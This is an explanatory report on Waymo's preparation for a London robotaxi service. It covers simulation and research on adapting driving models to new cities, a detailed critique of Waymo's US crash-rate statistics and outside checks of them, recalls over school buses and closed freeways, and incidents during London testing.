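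Latent Logic, a spin-off from the University of Oxford, worked on this problem using imitation learning, in which a model learns to behave like the people in recorded examples. Waymo bought Latent Logic in December 2019 and made it its Oxford base. Waymo describes its London and Oxford teams as its first abroad. The purchase gave Waymo British engineers and a method for simulating people, but it came almost six years before Waymo announced a London service.

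The other difficulty is working out what the sensors would have detected. If the simulated car moves two metres to the right of its recorded path, the simulator has to produce camera images from a position where none were recorded. Software can rebuild the street in three dimensions from the original images, but the resulting images become inaccurate when the new path is too far from the old one, because parts of the street are missing from the recording.

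The Waymo World Model generates the missing parts. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and creates interactive three-dimensional scenes (Waymo, 2026). Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. The resulting model can create scenes that the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in the road.

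Engineers control the model in three ways. They can change how the car drives, to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can change the road layout, the traffic lights and what other road users do. They can also describe a change in words, such as adding fog or making it dusk. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what the car's sensors would have detected. A more efficient version can run longer scenes, such as two vehicles negotiating a narrow lane.

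All of this would be useful in London, where engineers could turn one recorded encounter on a narrow street into hundreds of versions with different gaps, weather and levels of driver patience. But Waymo has not said whether it used the World Model to build its simulated London, and its published examples don't include the city. A generated street can also look realistic even when the people in it behave unrealistically. If the simulated drivers give way as Californians do, practicing with them more could make the car worse at driving in London.

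### How researchers measure realism

Waymo runs a public benchmark for this, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares simulated road users with real ones. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, give the basic idea as

$$\mathcal{R}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(\tau)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the path a person really took, $q(\tau)$ is the probability the simulation gave to that path, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many recorded paths. A good simulation often produces what people really did.

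For example, a recorded driver might slow to 12 mph to pass a parked van. If 8 of 32 simulated runs slow to about that speed, the simulation gave the real behaviour a probability of a quarter, and the logarithm of that is about −1.4. If only one run does, the logarithm is about −3.5, which is worse. The benchmark compares speed, acceleration, distance from other road users, collisions and leaving the road in this way, then combines the results into a single score. Even recorded human driving scores below 1, and in Singapore it scored about 0.86.

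The benchmark tests movement, so it can't show whether the World Model's images are accurate, and Waymo gave no realism figures when it introduced that model. Wang and colleagues also note that the benchmark does not directly assess horns, signals or courtesy gestures. It can detect that a car gave way but not the flash of headlights that settled who went first, which is a serious gap on London's narrow streets.

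### What happens when a model moves city

Wang and colleagues used the benchmark to study a move much like Waymo's, from Boston, where people drive on the right, to Singapore, where they drive on the left. Their data came from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving. They first trained a small model to copy human drivers in Boston, then tested it in nine-second simulations. It reached its destination 56% of the time in Boston and 42% of the time in Singapore.

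Cars left the road in 36% of the Singapore tests, which accounted for most of the failures there. Some drifted off streets that were narrower than Boston's, and in one example two cars each moved towards the right and collided head-on. Flipping the map so that Singapore drives on the right raised the success rate by less than two percentage points, so driving on the left was evidently only a small part of the problem. Road geometry, junctions and traffic density probably explain much of the rest.

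The researchers then let the model practise on a map of Singapore, without giving it any recordings of people driving there. They filled the simulated streets with copies of the model, each with its own destination. A copy gained one point for arriving and lost three quarters of a point for a collision or for leaving the road. The training also penalised the model for straying too far from its original style, so that it would keep driving roughly like a person. After the equivalent of 72 hours on a single specialist chip, the model succeeded in 87% to 94% of the tests, depending on the saved version.

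Practice on Boston's streets helped much less, so the local map mattered. A model that instead copied 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore, about eight hours of driving, succeeded only 55% of the time.

These results support Waymo's use of a simulated London, but Waymo has ties to the research. It funds Wang, and one of the two senior researchers, Shimon Whiteson, co-founded Latent Logic. The simulations also gave the cars perfect information about their surroundings, and even the adapted model failed several times in every hundred nine-second tests. One remaining fault was that it became too cautious around parked cars, because the maps did not show where people park along the kerb. This would be especially inconvenient in London.

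A second study, *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), tested SparseDrive, a planner that works from camera images, so the results include perception errors. The researchers trained it only on Boston data from nuScenes, another public dataset, and tested it on data from three districts of Singapore. They then let the planner adjust itself during the test. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took.

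| Test area | Path error before adjustment | Path error after | Collision rate before | Collision rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The error roughly doubled, and adjustment recovered between a tenth and just over a third of the loss. The collision rates count collisions between planned paths and objects in recordings, so they can't be used as crash rates. The figures also depend heavily on the set-up. *RoCA* (2025), which used the same planner for the same move, started with only about half as much error and reduced it from 0.544 to 0.492 metres. It reduced the collision rate from 0.114% to 0.096%.

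### How much local data is enough?

Several studies report large gains from very little local data, though some of their measures are weak. In *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), Li, Javanmardi and colleagues moved a planner to three unfamiliar areas of Aichi Prefecture in Japan. Training on 20 local scenes, mixed with 200 old ones to limit forgetting, reduced the average sideways offset from 12.4 to 6.9 metres. All 20 scenes came from one of the areas, so the benefit carried over to the other two.

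But offset here means the planned path's greatest sideways distance from the line of the starting lane, so a correct turn can score badly and a car that never moves scores perfectly. Li and colleagues found that two other methods got good scores partly by planning hardly any movement. In a separate test on nuPlan, they found that extra training reduced the offset but made the driving worse once the model controlled a simulated car.

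Forecasting models can improve quickly too. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) took a model trained on American motorways and tested it on a Chinese one. Its error in predicting a vehicle's position one second ahead fell from 7.08 metres to 1.43 metres after further training on data from about 729 Chinese vehicles. The 7.08-metre error is suspiciously large, since a vehicle's current speed gives a good idea of where it will be in a second. Differences in how the two datasets recorded traffic may account for part of it.

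Mirroring American footage makes it resemble driving on the left, but a system still needs to train on real local driving. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025), a steering model trained only on mirrored American video misread the road. The model did much better when it trained on mirrored video and then on real left-hand driving.

Waymo has far more local data than any of these studies used. At an average of 10 mph, even 20,000 miles of manual driving would take 2,000 hours, or 250 times the Singapore recordings that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. Waymo also has lidar, detailed maps and much larger models. The studies give good reason to expect the system to perform worse when it first drives in London, and some reason to expect local training to recover most of the loss. They can't show how often the adapted system would still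 make a rare but serious mistake.

### Is the system "generalizing very well"?

The co-founder Semafor quoted making this claim in April is Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive. He could draw on unpublished results from the closed course, the simulations and the first supervised drives. The figures Waymo published, the size of the manual baseline and the company's American safety record, don't measure how well the system drives in London.

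"Generalizing" can also mean either driving in a new country without local training data or adapting well after training on it. Nuro, an American rival, began driving in Tokyo in March 2026 without first training its system on Japanese driving data, as Claims Journal's *Nuro’s Self-Driving Car Tech Hits Tokyo Streets in First International Deployment* (2026) reported. Waymo had already collected London data and trained on it before Dolgov spoke, so the claim is that its system adapts well with local preparation. This is more modest and, given the research, more believable. Both companies had safety operators on board, so neither had shown that its system could drive abroad without one.

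Test results also depend on where a company tests. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compared driving models trained with and without data from the places where they were tested. On the same scenes, scores were 3.4 to 6.1 points lower without that data. A simple model that used no camera or lidar data lost only 1.5 points, so the others had apparently memorised something about the places themselves. Familiarity is useful for a taxi that stays within a mapped area, but a smooth drive down a London street that Waymo has recorded many times is weak evidence that the system can drive well elsewhere in the city. Results from streets kept out of training would be stronger evidence.

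Panigrahi makes a related argument, that Waymo's models improve as their data become more varied. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) offers some support. Jaiswal trained models to estimate how surprising a driving scene is and tested them on scenes from Miami and Austin. Training on 63,000 geographically mixed scenes produced 16.5% less surprise than training on 63,000 scenes from Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore. It also did better than training on 200,000 scenes from a single dataset. The result suggests that a model may improve more from driving in a new type of city than from more driving in Phoenix, although less surprise doesn't necessarily mean better driving.

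### Are American cities really grids?

Semafor contrasted London's medieval layout with the "largely grid-based" American cities where Waymo launched. Wells made the same point after riding in a Waymo in San Francisco, on "straight roads, through clean corners". The description fits Phoenix and much of San Francisco, but San Francisco also has steep hills, trams, heavy cycling and a main street that cuts diagonally across the grid, creating awkward junctions.

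The contrast has weakened as Waymo has expanded. In October 2026, Waymo (2026) announced larger service areas in Nashville and Orlando and opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Nashville's main roads radiate from the centre, and large parts of Orlando and Tampa have curving suburban streets. Atlanta, where Waymo has operated for longer, has no single grid either.

A crooked street plan is a small problem for a car with a detailed map. Boston has one of the least regular layouts of any large American city, and Wang and colleagues' Boston model still did poorly in Singapore. London will probably be difficult because its streets are narrow, parked cars take up much of the width, and drivers often have to work out between themselves who goes first. American suburbs, even those with curving roads, rarely offer much practice at that.

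### What Tokyo adds

Tokyo is the closest precedent. Traffic there drives on the left, and the city has many narrow streets without separate pavements. Drivers from Nihon Kotsu, Tokyo's largest taxi company, began driving Waymo's cars manually in April 2025. The Robot Report listed learning to drive on the left among the aims, and Claims Journal (2025) reported that supervised self-driving would follow the initial mapping.

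By March 2026, Waymo's cars in Tokyo were driving themselves with Nihon Kotsu staff at the wheel (Waymo, 2026). In *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, published on 14 September 2026, Waymo announced a driverless service for 2027. It said the cars could handle narrow neighbourhood roads and dense crowds, but gave no figures and said it was still validating the technology. News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027* confirmed that the test cars still had drivers on board.

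Waymo's driving in Tokyo has probably helped in London. Panigrahi says that Waymo trains its models on data from its whole fleet, and its cars had driven on the left in Tokyo for about eight months before the first ones appeared in London. Japanese road signs and driving habits are different, but some lessons about lane position and turning across traffic should carry over.

Tokyo also gives a rough idea of how long the process takes. Even if the Tokyo service opens on the first day of 2027, almost 21 months will have passed since manual driving began there. In London, where manual driving began in December 2025, the same interval would end in late summer 2027. London could be faster, since Japanese approvals may account for some of the wait and Waymo moved from manual to supervised driving in London in only four months. But Waymo started in Tokyo eight months earlier and still had not removed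 its safety drivers there by mid-September 2026.

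## How safe have Waymo's driverless cars been in the United States?

Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same American cities. Waymo's own data show 82% fewer, and an outside study that used a different method found 81% fewer. The cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they also prevent deaths. Crash figures leave out some of the system's known faults, such as driving past stopped school buses.

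### The newest figures

The 92% reduction in serious and fatal injury crashes that Waymo cited in April 2026 was based on 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025. Waymo has published two updates since.

| Release | Driverless miles | Serious or fatal injury | Airbag opened | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, data to December 2025 | 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
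| Waymo (2026), data to March 2026 | 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, data to June 2026 | 271 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The newest release covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but not the cities where Waymo opened more recently. The comparison excludes freeways (motorways) because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. It includes crashes that other people caused.

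The most serious category contains very few crashes. Waymo reports a 94.82% reduction on its data page, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The percentages in the two earlier releases are also consistent with three crashes. The improvement from 92% to 95% therefore seems to come from Waymo driving another 100 million miles without counting any more crashes of this kind.

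That is encouraging, but the total of three could still rise. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report says that somebody died or suffered an incapacitating injury. If it can't get the report before publication, which is most likely with recent crashes, it marks the crash as "unknown".

### Which crashes count

Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA publishes the reports, and Waymo lists which ones it used, so other researchers can repeat the count.

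A crash counts as "any injury" if anyone involved was hurt or claims to have been, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, and crashes in which its car was legally parked. Police crash data leave out human-driven vehicles in both situations, so counting these crashes for Waymo alone would make the comparison unfair.

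Waymo then divides crashes by miles driven, because a growing fleet will have more crashes even if each car drives just as safely. In Los Angeles, for example, Waymo's crashes tripled as the fleet expanded, but the rate per mile fell (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*).

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human benchmark from the same two numbers, crashes and miles driven. It takes the crash counts from state databases of police reports and the mileage from official traffic estimates. It includes only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates.

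The next step is to adjust the human benchmark for where Waymo drives. For example, human drivers might have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two per million in its suburbs. If Waymo does 80% of its driving in the centre, a fair benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2 injury crashes per million miles. If people do most of their driving in the suburbs, the citywide average would be lower and would make Waymo look worse than it is. Waymo makes this adjustment with a map divided into many small areas.

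The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This is correct because if two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, each has had one crash in 100 miles. Counting one crash in 200 miles would make them look twice as safe as they are. A collision between a Waymo car and a human-driven car counts once in Waymo's total because that total doesn't include the other driver's miles.

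Finally, Waymo corrects for crashes that human drivers never report. An NHTSA study estimated that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to police. Waymo applies this correction only to the "any injury" benchmark, and leaving the serious-injury and airbag-deployment benchmarks uncorrected probably favours the human drivers slightly.

### From crashes to a percentage

Waymo's rate for crashes with any injury is 0.67 per million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes. The benchmark rate is 3.77 per million miles, so human drivers would have had about 1,023 crashes over the same distance. The difference is 841, the number Waymo publishes, and the reduction is

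$$1-\frac{182}{1{,}023}\approx 0.82$$

or 82%. In September, Waymo turned this into a claim that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That is an estimate of what human drivers would have done, with one injured person assumed per crash.

The correction for unreported crashes makes a moderate difference. Without it, the benchmark would fall to about 696 crashes and the reduction to 74%. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary between cities, so the national estimate of 32% could be too high or too low for these five cities.

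Chance also affects the count. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the number of crashes reasonably well. For 182 crashes, it runs from about 157 to 210, which means a reduction of 79% to 85%. For three crashes, it runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction in serious injuries could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The difference between 92% and 95% in successive releases is well within that range. Both calculations treat the benchmark as exact. Chance has little effect on the benchmark because it rests on billions of miles, but mistakes in it could matter more than chance in the crash counts.

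### Where the difference is largest

Waymo's advantage varies a great deal by type of crash. The table shows some of the main types for crashes with any injury.

| Type of crash | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
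| Involving only one vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably ran into the Waymo car. A careful automated system can avoid hitting the vehicle in front, but it has less control over whether the vehicle behind hits it.

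The same pattern appeared in earlier data. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, using the method that Waymo's data page now follows. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. By June 2026, Waymo had driven nearly five times as far, and the results had changed little.

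### Did anyone outside Waymo check?

Waymo wrote most of these studies, chose the method and has a great deal to gain from the result. Peer review and public crash reports reduce the risk of bias, but they can't rule out a series of reasonable choices that all happen to favour the company.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, which also paid for the work. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers had failed to report.

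They started with 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024, which included many duplicates and covered 977 separate incidents. They excluded about a quarter of the incidents because they happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or didn't involve anything they considered a crash. They judged that 159 of the remaining 736 were, or might have been, serious enough to report. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles.

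Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. The researchers thought the Waymo car was the main cause, or might have been, in 10 of the 64 crashes.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the paper was still a preprint in July. But the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo's cars, and at least two of the three had to agree on each case. When they checked their judgements against the reports, they found signs of police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of those they had ruled out. The count for human drivers also left out any crashes they had failed to report, so the method probably understates Waymo's advantage.

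The study is not completely independent of Waymo. Two of its authors had previously worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for research of this kind. It also relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to publish theirs. But the 68% result would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the miles it claimed. The company also has to report its driving to California's regulator, so an error that large would be hard to hide.

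IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepted that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but said that the federal reporting system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). Reading every report by hand will soon be impractical as the fleets grow.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoided the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types. It covered every company that files reports with NHTSA and found a pattern consistent with Kusano's results. This is weaker support, because the mix of crash types can't show how often crashes happen.

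### San Francisco and the choice of benchmark

Teoh and colleagues found much less benefit in San Francisco than elsewhere. Waymo's crash rate there was 35% below the human rate, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. In Austin it was 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo's data page, by contrast, shows San Francisco as one of its best cities, with 90% fewer injury crashes.

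Most of the gap seems to come from the benchmarks. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay where Waymo's cars didn't then operate. Waymo's gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

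Waymo's approach is better in principle, since driving in a crowded city centre is riskier than driving in a suburb. But its San Francisco result depends heavily on getting the adjustment right. As a rough test, correcting the IIHS benchmark for unreported crashes in the same way as Waymo's raises it to about 1.9. Compared with that, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be 64% lower instead of 90%. The cars would still be much safer than human drivers, but Waymo's headline figure would overstate the difference.

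Other differences are harder to adjust for. Quartz (2026) reported the objection that Waymo's cars only use urban roads that the company has mapped. Comparing them with human drivers on the same roads addresses much of this objection, but the results can't be extended to roads the cars have never used. Waymo also can't adjust the comparison for time of day, because the official mileage estimates are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, and 41% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If Waymo drives more at night than most people do, the benchmark understates how often human drivers would crash if they drove at the same hours.

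### Is the average driver the right comparison?

The benchmark average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that its cars are replacing this mix of drivers, and that nobody records how many miles sober people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. The average is the right one for estimating how many crashes a city would avoid if robotaxis replaced a typical mix of drivers, but it is less useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful minicab driver.

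There is little evidence on how Waymo compares with professional drivers. Waymo says no public data would allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's early San Francisco service with human Uber drivers there and found a lower crash rate for Waymo. But the service had covered only about a million driverless miles, and the study included many minor collisions.

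Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, with better brakes and crash protection. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested how much this matters in a study that Waymo published in 2024. They compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same postal areas. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. When they limited the comparison to human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

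Newer cars therefore explain only a small part of the difference. Liability claims are also useful evidence because people usually make them against whoever they think was to blame, which excludes many of the crashes in which someone else ran into a Waymo. However, the study is now old, and Waymo was one of its two sponsors.

### Do empty cars make the figures look better?

Unlike a human-driven car, a driverless car may have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard found that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. In the IIHS study, the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. No one was hurt in 25 of those 31 crashes, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the Waymo had people inside.

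Carrying fewer people must lower the injury rate somewhat, but it can't explain most of the reduction. Waymo's airbags open whether or not anybody is on board, and crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle are also down by 82%. The reductions for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car, are even larger. Putting fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, unless the empty cars add enough traffic to cause crashes elsewhere.

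### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo could have expected one fatal crash in the 50 million miles the study covered. It had none, which could easily have been luck.

Over 271 million miles, the same rate gives about six. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In San Francisco in January, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another of the vehicles. In Tempe, Arizona, in September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and a second car then hit the rider.

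Waymo lists only three crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, so if that count is complete, at most three were fatal. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be about a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes and about a 15% chance of three or fewer. The record is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the cars prevent deaths. The estimate that human drivers would have had six fatal crashes may also be too high, because the human figures include faster suburban roads, where crashes are more often fatal.

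Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of data with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo Driver in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is plausible, since drunk driving and speeding cause many deaths, but the test could only include crashes that human drivers had caused, so it couldn't reveal new kinds of fatal mistakes the software might make.

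Several serious crashes have happened since the newest data ended in June 2026. Two were in Los Angeles. In July, a car hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo (The Machine Record, *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). In September, an SUV on the wrong side of the road ran head-on into a Waymo that was slowing down, and its driver reported serious injuries (The Machine Record, *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). In Phoenix on 16 November, a speeding car hit a Waymo that had stopped at a junction, leaving one person with life-threatening injuries (The Machine Record, *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*).

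The Waymo car doesn't appear to have caused any of the three. All of them could still count against it, because Waymo records the worst injury in the whole chain of events, whoever was responsible. If the police class all three injuries as serious, Waymo's total will double to six. That would still be 90% fewer than the 58 expected by June.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact. According to Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

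Even if that estimate is right, it only covers what happened once the child was visible. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time, with a vehicle blocking the view. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had driven cautiously enough. The National Transportation Safety Board opened another, and its investigations usually take a year or more.

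### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. In one case, remote assistance gave the car incorrect information, but that error did not account for the whole problem. Waymo said it had finished installing corrected software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall the following month. The recall covered 3,067 cars, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). Waymo carries out this kind of recall by updating the software, so the cars don't have to go to a garage.

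Waymo had declared a dangerous fault fixed, but the update didn't solve the problem. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, and said that most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the corrected software was in place (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). This doesn't necessarily mean that the cars got worse, since the fleet has grown and people were probably looking out for violations by then.

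None of these incidents had caused a collision when Waymo filed the recall, so they don't appear in its crash rates. Those rates wouldn't reflect the danger of passing stopped buses until a car hit a child. Crash data also leave out most cases in which a stationary robotaxi blocks a road or an ambulance (thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2026, reposted from The Verge).

### Closed freeways

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Some had driven past signs closing a slip road and into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

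In November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately holding back traffic.

Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to obey police officers directing traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the number of cars recalled at 4,488, the whole fleet, though an earlier report gave 3,871. Waymo described the recalls as voluntary and said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

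The published crash comparison excludes freeways, so it couldn't have revealed this problem. Construction zones also have workers on foot close to fast traffic, so the lack of injuries so far is limited reassurance. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reported that Waymo had already installed an update for the police signals but was still developing the one for closed lanes.

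## What has testing in London shown, and what would prove the cars safe there?

Nobody outside Waymo can yet calculate a crash rate for its cars in London, because the company has not published how far they have driven themselves there, and a person was driving in the best-documented incidents. Waymo's American record gives good reason to expect that its cars will have fewer injury crashes than the average London driver. With 100 cars and no safety drivers, Waymo could probably confirm this in about a year, but the same fleet would need most of a century to show that the cars also prevent deaths.

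### What the public record contains

Waymo (2026) has given only one mileage figure for London, the "tens of thousands of miles" that people drove manually before 14 April. The size of its London fleet is also uncertain. One version of the terms of reference for the London Assembly's inquiry (London Assembly, 2026) gives 100 vehicles, while London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* (2026) gives 24. Waymo's American cars were each averaging about 1,300 miles a week in the spring. At that rate, 24 cars would have covered roughly 1.1 million miles in London between 14 April and early December, and 100 cars roughly 4.5 million. The true mileage is probably lower than either estimate, since people still do some of the driving.

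The most widely reported incident happened in late April, about a week after the cars began driving themselves. A Waymo car went through police tape in Harlesden, north-west London, where officers were investigating a double stabbing. According to an AI-written entry in OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Taxi Disrupts London Crime Scene During Testing* (2026), the car narrowly missed a police car. LBC reported that officers spoke to the person inside before the car reversed away. Waymo said that a "validation driver" had been in full control and that it had suspended the driver, according to Highways News' *Trial and error* (2026).

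Waymo also said its system would probably have recognised the cordon and stopped, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Test Car Enters Taped-Off London Crime Scene During Police Response*. That may be true, but Waymo gave no evidence for it. In November, California's regulator said that a Waymo had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. The Harlesden incident is evidence about Waymo's staff, not its software. In a petition reproduced by Wembley Matters (2026), local campaigners missed this distinction when they complained of vehicles that fail to recognise police cordons. Their demand for a public log of safety breaches, near misses and traffic violations in London was better justified.

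Residents of Elder Street, a dead end in Shoreditch, saw a Waymo get into difficulty three times in one week. Footage from 4.15 one morning shows it mounting the kerb as it tries to reverse out. Highways News did not report whether a person or the system was driving. Waymo said it wanted to test across the city but had limited its cars' access to the street because of the complaints. Elder Street is probably the small Shoreditch street that Panigrahi mentioned in June, though Panigrahi gave a different reason for avoiding it.

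On 27 June, a Waymo car hit a motorcyclist on the Old Kent Road in south London. The car was pulling out of a queue to turn right, and the motorcyclist was coming the other way. Waymo told the journalist James O'Malley that a specialist was driving manually, that the collision was at low speed and that the motorcyclist could stand and walk afterwards. In a newsletter article, O'Malley (2026) adds, without saying who told him, that the system had been driving along the road until the specialist switched it off in the stationary traffic.

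O'Malley treats the collision as evidence against human drivers, but it is also a reminder that handing over control carries a risk. Nobody has explained why the specialist took over. If the crash came within 30 seconds of the specialist taking over, American rules would have required Waymo to report it as one involving an automated system.

A traffic offence is harder to establish. DM News (2026) described a dashcam clip from Facebook in which someone throws a brick at a Waymo test car, which then drives away through a red light. The site assumed, probably correctly, that the safety driver had taken over, but it had no confirmation from Waymo or the police.

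Other reports don't identify the company. Christian Wolmar, a transport writer and long-standing critic of self-driving cars, cycled past a test car that had stopped in a single-lane, one-way street. In *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026), he writes that the car could not determine whether a vehicle that was parking was in its way, though he could only guess at the reason. He also mentions an incident involving ambulances but gives no details.

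The London Assembly Transport Committee heard about "vehicle hesitancy and unexpected manoeuvres causing risk". Its chair, Caroline Russell, did not name an operator in the report's foreword. The committee had also taken evidence about San Francisco, so some of these problems may not have occurred in London.

Journalists' rides add little evidence about safety, and the best-known ones were with Wayve, not Waymo. In February, Chan (2026) watched a Wayve car handle jaywalkers, cyclists and roadworks in heavy traffic, braking firmly once in about three miles. A car could complete thousands of rides like that and still be more dangerous than a human driver, because human drivers also travel very long distances between serious crashes.

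### What Britain and California make companies publish

From 2015, California required companies testing with safety drivers to report each car's mileage every year, along with each time a person took over because the technology had failed or safety required it. Companies also had to report collisions within ten days, and all these reports were public.

Britain has no equivalent. The government's code of practice for trials expects companies to publish safety information and evaluations, but it is guidance, not law. The transport minister Lord Hendy says in TaxiPoint's *Government weighs-up publication of autonomous vehicle ‘near miss’ incident data* that incidents in trials with a safety driver fall under a standard reporting framework, and that the DfT regularly publishes the data.

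Hendy may have meant the national collision records, which cover only collisions that the police know about and in which somebody was hurt. The Old Kent Road collision should qualify, but the Harlesden cordon and Elder Street incidents would not. The DfT normally publishes a full year's records the following September, so complete figures for 2026 are unlikely before September 2027.

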